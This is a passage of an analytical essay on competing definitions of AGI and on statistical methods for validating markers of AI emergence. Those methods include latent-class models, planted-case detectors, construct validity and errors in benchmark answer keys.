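*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines several levels of performance instead of a single threshold, and rates performance separately from breadth. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, with two further levels above that. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classifies the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI". It does not list the tasks to be tested,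 so two assessors could reach different ratings by testing different things.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take its components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. There are ten components, each worth 10% of the total:

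- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from one session to the next.

The equal weights are a choice that the theory does not require. Psychologists derived the map from how abilities vary among people, nearly all of whom can remember the previous day, so it provides little guidance on how to rate a mind that cannot.

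Harnesses also complicate this scale. A developer can make up for missing storage by keeping a very long history in the model's context, and Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Compaction in the Provider Adapter is arguably one of them. Such a workaround can succeed in a single ARC-AGI-3 game because the game is short, but it may fail on a job that lasts for months.

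### Rules written for forecasters and lawyers

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Their rules need to leave as little as possible to opinion, because someone has to decide which forecasts were right. Both questions require a single unified system that can pass every test on a list and can, for example, explain how it reached its answers.

| Area | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
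|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level APPS programming problems at the first attempt |
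| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car, using suitable robotic parts |

The lists keep the criteria from changing later, but they also lock in early guesses about what would be difficult. The Loebner competition has since stopped running. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which would be very hard to verify for a model trained on much of the web. A system with every ability the criteria were meant to test could therefore fail a strict reading of them.

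Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten substantially different tasks. According to the AGI Society, they regard success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Allowing two failures protects this milestone, unlike the Metaculus lists, against one badly chosen task.

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI, because they were to end when OpenAI reached it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording over time. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later, unpublished agreement reportedly set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but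 a useful product could earn that much without being generally intelligent, and price competition could keep a highly intelligent system below the threshold.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim, and Microsoft (2025) stated that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel did so. The panel would still have needed a standard for AGI, but it apparently never had to find one. In April 2026 the companies made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no panel remains.

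When Brockman made his claim just over four months later, it had no contractual effect and nobody had to verify it. The charter's definition still stood. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval is closer to the charter's wording than a set of puzzle games is. Still, the omission doesn't prove that Astra would have done badly, and the blog grants that even a high score on such short tasks would not establish AGI.

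### One profile and three verdicts

These milestones would give conflicting results even for a system whose abilities everyone knew exactly. For example, a hypothetical model has an uneven profile like GPT-5's but is stronger. Out of ten, it scores 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 9 each for knowledge, reasoning, vision, hearing and speed, 8 for working memory, 7 for retrieval and 0 for long-term storage. It is better than the median skilled adult at most tasks that can be completed in one session, and it has no robotic body.

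| Milestone | Verdict | Effect of the missing memory |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | 80%, so not AGI | Costs the full 10 points |
| *Levels of AGI* | Competent AGI | None, if most tasks don't need it |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Not yet | None, because the model already fails on the car |

The middle verdict is the least certain. An assessor who gives heavy weight to learning new skills could rate the model only "emerging", because it loses each new skill when the session ends.

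If the system's developers gave it a perfect long-term memory, it would rise to 90% on the first scale but move no closer to passing on the third. If they gave it capable robot hands instead, only the Metaculus result could change. The developers could truthfully say that they had built AGI under one definition but not another, even if everyone agreed on the measurements.

The total of 80% also doesn't show how much the individual scores vary. A model that scored 8 on everything would get the same total and might be much more useful to work with.

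### Moved goalposts or narrower tests

When a system passes a milestone, people often decide that the milestone never meant what its supporters thought.

One view is that sceptics keep raising the standard for AGI as AI improves. The consultancy Forrester takes this view in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which complains that the industry has spent years extending the definition. Forrester kept the definition it had published 13 months earlier, found that Astra met it and announced that AGI was here, at the first of four stages. The ARC-AGI series gives this view some support, because a tester who always picks tasks that current models fail will always find that they fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the paper on the third version calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally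 a moving target".

The test may instead have measured something narrower than intended. People choose a milestone because humans who reach it tend to have many other abilities. Someone who does well in a hard mathematics exam can almost certainly also remember last week's conversation, so nobody thinks to test for that. A machine that acquires its abilities in a different way can pass the test but lack other abilities that a human who passed would have.

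High scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI may no longer measure the ability to deal with novelty, which was the tests' purpose. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code the puzzles use. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. It believes models can now train on so many similar puzzles that they hardly need to adapt to a new one.

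Dates help to separate the two readings, because a critic who explains only after the event why a test didn't count is open to suspicion. ARC Prize is in a better position because it says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It treated the benchmark as a test that an AGI should be able to pass, but that lesser systems could pass too. Forrester also fixed its definition in advance. The two organisations disagree about Astra because they had committed to different standards, and neither changed its standard to reach its verdict.

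OpenAI is harder to defend against the charge because it claimed the milestone without saying which definition it was using. The definition in its charter remained unchanged and untested.

Work from the following months leans towards the narrower reading. In November, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) used the ARC-AGI benchmarks to study how systems adapt, treating the benchmarks as diagnostic references rather than definitions of reasoning. By then Artificial Analysis had a harder version of its index, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put Astra third with 57 points, behind models from Google and Anthropic. In December, the blogger thezvi judged in *AI #197* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

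Chollet has suggested a stopping rule for the series. In 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion stays fixed, but applying it depends on how inventive the designers are. Failing to find such tasks is weaker evidence that AGI has arrived than finding them would be that it hasn't. ARC Prize's current plans may not fit the rule. For the next generation of benchmarks, the foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Hardly any of the people who played the games in San Francisco could design a better AI system, so failing a self-improvement test would not show that a model is less general than they are.

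## Testing a marker when there are no agreed right answers

ARC Prize can check whether a model has finished a game, but there is no agreed right answer on whether the model is generally intelligent. Researchers in other fields, such as medicine, have ways to evaluate a test without such answers. They can compare several imperfect tests, try a test on artificial cases, check whether its results fit other evidence, or record a prediction and wait to see whether it comes true. Each method relies on an assumption instead, and these assumptions are harder to defend for emergence than for most diseases.

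### Two imperfect markers

A gold standard is a test that doctors accept as error-free. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. Medical researchers without one often give the same people two imperfect tests and compare the results.

Suppose researchers apply two markers of emergence to 100 AI systems. Both markers flag the same 40 systems, each flags 10 more that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 40. The markers agree on 80 of the 100 systems, but the table gives four possible explanations for this agreement, all of which produce exactly these counts.

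| Explanation | Systems with the property | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both markers are good | 50% | Right about 89% of the time | Right about 89% of the time |
| One marker is perfect | 50% | Always right | Right 80% of the time |
| Both markers flag too many systems | 37.5% | Finds every case, but also flags 20% of the other systems | Same as A |
| Both markers are usually wrong | 50% | Wrong about 89% of the time | Wrong about 89% of the time |

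The 89% figure assumes that half the systems have the property and that each marker is right with probability a. Both markers then flag a system with probability ½a² + ½(1 − a)². Setting this equal to 0.4 gives a² − a + 0.1 = 0, which has the solutions 0.887 and 0.113. Markers that are right 11% of the time therefore fit the data as well as markers that are right 89% of the time.

Testing a million systems instead of 100 would not help, because the same four explanations would predict the same percentages. The data contain too few independent numbers to determine the five unknowns: the share of systems that have the property, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each marker. The four observed counts must add up to 100, so only three can vary independently.

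Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out when tests' error rates can be estimated without knowing the right answers. R tests applied to S populations give (2ᴿ − 1)S independent frequencies, from which researchers have to estimate (2R + 1)S unknowns. Three tests in one population give seven of each, so the unknowns can generally be estimated.

A second population also provides enough data to estimate the error rates, provided that each marker has the same error rates in both populations and that the property is more common in one than in the other. The second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, making six of each. Suppose that 10 systems in a second group of 100 have the property. If both markers are right 89% of the time, they will flag about nine systems together and 10 each alone. If marker A is perfect and marker B is right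 80% of the time, they will flag eight together, A will flag two alone, and B will flag 18 alone. Researchers don't need to know in advance that 10 systems have the property, because they estimate that figure along with the error rates.

Even then, every solution has a mirror image in which the systems with and without the property swap places and the markers are wrong as often as they were right. Hui and Walter exclude the mirror image by assuming that the established test is better than chance. This is reasonable for a test that doctors already use, but whether a marker of emergence is better than chance is part of what researchers want to find out. Agreed negative cases can help, because a marker that flags nearly every untrained network probably has its positive and negative results reversed.

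Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a sanatorium in Missouri. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis they had confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, and found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of cases, respectively. The estimates agree well with these results, but the comparison doesn't check the estimates of false positives, because all 362 patients were ill. Researchers have no equivalent of the laboratory culture for confirming emergence.

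### Markers that share mistakes

These calculations assume that the tests make independent mistakes. A mistake by one test must not make a mistake by the other more likely, either among people who have the disease or among people who don't. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is harder to defend in their own example, which used two skin tests.

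Shared mistakes can reverse a ranking of markers. Suppose half the systems have the property, and markers A and B are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes. Marker C is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs. A and B always agree, while C agrees with them on only 66% of systems. If we assume that all three markers make mistakes independently, we will estimate that A and B are perfect and that C is right only 66% of the time, even though C is the most accurate.

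In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) give two common reasons why tests make the same mistakes. The tests may depend on the same biological mechanism, or some patients may have a severe form of the disease that every test detects easily. They simulated groups of 500 patients whose true condition they knew, and confirmed that wrongly assuming that tests err independently biases the estimated error rates. Wrongly treating one imperfect test as a gold standard made other tests look at least 10% worse at correctly identifying healthy people. They recommend allowing for shared mistakes even when researchers aren't sure there are any, because doing so loses little precision.

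But allowing for a link between two tests adds an unknown to the model. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that each such term uses up one independent frequency, so researchers need more tests, more populations or outside knowledge. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) write in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* that models that assume different links can give different error rates even when each fits the data well, so the ambiguity in the table of four explanations returns in a more complicated form.

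There are several reasons to expect markers of emergence to share mistakes. Two AI judges of misalignment agreed with each other much more closely than with a person. Several statistics for the small Shakespeare model came from the same generated text. A very large model may set off every marker at once, whether or not it has the property being tested for. In that case, the analysis may be estimating how well the markers detect size rather than the property.

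The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population. They add that the method can perform very poorly when the property is about equally common in both populations. To get two groups of AI systems with very different rates of emergence, a researcher would probably choose small old models and large new ones, but a marker is unlikely to have the same error rates in both.

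Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also review some simpler alternatives from medicine. One is to use a third test only on the cases where two tests disagree. In the example of 100 systems, researchers would retest 20 and never check the other 80, on which both markers might be wrong. They report that researchers typically advise against this approach because its estimates are biased. Researchers can also combine several tests by a rule, such as counting the property as present if two out of three tests are positive, or ask a panel of experts. For emergence, the rule or panel would in effect supply a definition.

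### Detectors tested on planted cases

Engineers can create a known right answer by planting the event that a detector should find. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to test a detector of sudden accelerations in AI progress. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. An acceleration in overall progress differs from emergence, but it poses a similar problem because nobody can observe a model's overall capability directly.

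They first put models and benchmarks on one scale using the formula

Score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks gives an estimate of C for every model, even for models that never took the same test.

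The detector then plots the capability of the leading models against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It reports an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor. To test it, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability grew steadily until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of speed within two to three months if all the models accelerated.

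Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely reported one in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the detector never missed one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. They therefore recommend using the detector to prompt further investigation, not as proof of an acceleration.

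On real data, the detector placed a breakpoint in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues had set. They find support in the work of METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. In 2024, the doubling time for this length fell from about seven months to about four. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and Ho and colleagues say that their own benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Together, the two results are decent evidence that progress on such tasks sped up, and weaker evidence about AI abilities in general.

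The 38% figure applies to the real world only if the artificial data resemble real data. Ho and colleagues added noise that follows a bell curve, but three of the four statistical tests they ran on the real deviations rejected that distribution. Each planted acceleration also has a single sharp corner, which is the shape the detector fits. The detector might miss an acceleration that builds up over two years. Real developers also choose which benchmarks to report, whereas the benchmarks for the artificial models were selected at random.

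A failure on planted cases is therefore more informative than a success. A detector that raises false alarms on clean artificial data is unlikely to do better on messy real data, but one that succeeds may have been tested only on the kind of event its designers expected.

### Simulated emergence

For emergence itself, planting a case means first deciding what to plant. A section by Andrey Ustyuzhanin in *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), by Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, proposes a benchmark built on simulated events called "mini-bangs", each with four stages:

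- **Buildup.** The system becomes more complex.
- **Closure.** A feedback loop forms that sustains itself.
- **Irreversibility.** The system locks into a new way of behaving.
- **Latent generality.** The new structure makes further innovations possible.

His model case is a collection of molecules that suddenly turns into a self-sustaining chemical network. One simulation would bring a system to the verge of such an event, and more detailed simulations would then follow what happens. An AI agent would study disguised code from these simulations and explain what is happening, and its explanations would be scored against known answers. The proposed scale rises from noticing an anomaly (level 1) through explaining the mechanism (level 5) to causing new mini-bangs (level 8).

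The proposal concerns whether an AI can recognise emergence in other systems, not whether the AI itself has emergent properties. Researchers could still run other markers on the same simulations and count their errors, but the scores would depend on accepting the four stages as a definition of emergence. *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (Chen, Du and Wang, 2024) uses a different definition. Its detector looks for the moments when an emergent pattern forms or dissolves, and its introductory example is a traffic jam. A detector that flagged a jam that clears after an hour would be right by this definition but wrong by Ustyuzhanin's, which requires irreversibility.

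Some planted cases are more realistic because researchers plant them in real models. Lindsey, for example, injected concepts into a model and knew which trials contained one. The network that learned modular addition is another kind of known case, because nobody planted its method but researchers recovered it afterwards. Both cases avoid unrealistic simulations, but an injected vector may still differ from a thought the model produces by itself, and a method that fits in a one-layer network may tell us little about larger ones.

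### Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence

Researchers can also evaluate a marker by examining its construct validity. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers must do this whenever no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality they want to measure. They proposed stating a theory that connects the quality to other qualities and to things people can observe, then testing whether the scores behave as the theory predicts.

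If a test measures introspection in language models, for example, its scores should correlate with those of other introspection tests (convergent evidence) and should not simply track how talkative the models are (discriminant evidence). They should also help predict something that matters outside the test, such as which models notice their own mistakes (predictive evidence).

Convergent evidence is weak without discriminant evidence. Suppose a multiple-choice test of reasoning correlates at 0.5 with a written test of reasoning and at 0.8 with a multiple-choice test of vocabulary. Together, these correlations suggest that scores depend more on the format than on reasoning, although the first would look encouraging alone.

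Two language model benchmarks can agree closely just because both reflect overall capability, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Ho and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from a single capability number per model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. A better test would subtract the score that overall capability predicts and examine the remainder. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Such differences are a more promising place to look for a distinct ability.

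Ho and colleagues also tested whether high scores could come from companies optimising their models for well-known benchmarks. They compared benchmarks for which AI companies had published results with those for which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published ones, about as much as the leading models gain in two or three months, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large. The comparison therefore gives no clear evidence that gaming distorts the overall scale, though it doesn't rule out gaming of a particular benchmark.

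For predictive evidence, they used 60% of the models that METR had measured to work out how capability relates to task length, then predicted the task lengths for the other 40%. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for predictions based on a single science benchmark, GPQA Diamond. They chose the held-out models at random instead of holding out later releases, so the result shows that the scale can fill gaps in existing data, which is easier than predicting what future models will do.

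Benchmarks can also lose the variation in scores that all such evidence needs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated models well. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better, but it made no difference whether the test data were public. If every new model scores 98%, the benchmark's correlation with another test is mostly noise, whatever it measured when scores were spread out.

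Benchmark developers often omit even basic statistical checks. In the 2025 review *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without these, readers can't tell whether a difference between two models' scores is due to chance. Even with them, readers would still need to know what the scores measure.

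Cronbach and Meehl also recognised a weakness in their approach. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the intended quality, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A well-established theory makes a failure harder to explain away. Theories of emergence in AI are young, so someone who likes a marker can usually keep it after a failed prediction by revising the theory.

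### Predictions recorded in advance

Writing the prediction down first can limit such revisions. The version of the surprise test that records a designer's expectations already does this. For a statistical marker, the record would specify the systems, the quantity, the cut-off and the null model, because choosing any of these after seeing the results can turn a negative result into a positive one. It would also specify an outcome that people on both sides can observe.

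Since there is no agreement on which systems are emergent, a marker has to be tested against a consequence of emergence, such as a model failing at a task when researchers disable a particular component, or a product breaking down in conditions its makers had not tried.

A correct prediction is weaker evidence for a marker when the outcome was likely anyway. Suppose a marker predicts that five models will all show a certain behaviour, and they do. If each had a 50% chance of showing it, all five would show it by luck about 3% of the time. If 80% of all models show the behaviour, this would happen about 33% of the time, and always predicting "yes" would do as well as the marker. A useful set of predictions therefore includes some systems for which the marker and a simpler rule disagree.

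Ho and colleagues made a forecast that anyone can check. If the trend in their data continues, the leading model in October 2028 will have a capability of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They convert this to a task length and estimate that such a model could complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also tested the method on past data. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, probably because companies then introduced models that reason at length before answering. They deliberately chose this unfavourable date, which makes the small error more convincing.

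If the 2028 forecast comes true, that will support the trend and the conversion to task length. It won't show that the scale measures general capability, because a narrower quantity could also grow steadily.

### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark's official answers may be wrong even when everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs.

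If those tests rejected every correct repair that differed from the expected one, an excellent programmer could score as low as 84%. A higher score might then reflect familiarity with the expected repairs more than skill, and the audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A jump from 80% to 95% on such a benchmark would therefore be hard to interpret.

The audit could miss errors in the same way as retesting only the cases where two medical tests disagree. OpenAI examined problems that models tended to fail, which can reveal tests that reject good repairs, but tests that accept bad repairs would mostly be among the problems that models passed.

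Mathematics has stricter standards of correctness, but its benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them. Corrections can create an apparent jump in ability. If 20% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 80%, then 100% once someone corrects the answers, although the model hasn't changed. Anyone who plots scores over time therefore needs to rescore old models with the new answers.

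These faults are serious, but people can find and repair them. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes benchmarks in general as fundamentally broken but fixable. An auditor who finds a wrong answer in FrontierMath can show the proof to the person who wrote the problem, and both will usually accept the result because they agree on what a proof is.

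### Facts and definitions

No such audit is possible if people disagree about what they are looking for. Suppose that marker A detects jumps in ability and marker B detects synergy in the same 100 systems. Fifty systems have a jump and 50 have synergy, including 40 that have both, and neither marker makes a mistake. The counts are again 40 systems flagged by both markers, 10 by each marker alone, and 40 by neither.

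A researcher who treats both markers as tests for "emergence" could conclude that each is wrong 11% of the time. A third marker or a second population might produce a single set of error rates, but those rates would be for an unnamed property the markers share. The counts don't show whether the 20 disagreements are mistakes or differences in meaning.

A disagreement is about definitions rather than facts if it would remain even with complete information. If two researchers disagree about whether a network's accuracy jumps between two sizes, more test questions, training runs and intermediate sizes should settle it. If they agree on every measurement but one still says that a jump isn't emergence without a new internal mechanism, more data won't help. Planted cases and predictions can't settle a disagreement about definitions either. Planted cases show how well a marker finds what somebody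 planted, and two people can accept the same prediction while using different words for the result.

Part of a dispute about definitions can sometimes be turned into a factual question if people state what they want a definition for. A regulator who wants early warning of dangerous abilities could compare jumps, synergy and internal mechanisms by how often each preceded such an ability and how many false alarms each produced. The result could give the regulator a good reason to prefer one definition. A physicist who wants to know when a system needs a new kind of description would have no reason to adopt the same definition, because a marker can be excellent at predicting danger without showing when a new description is needed.
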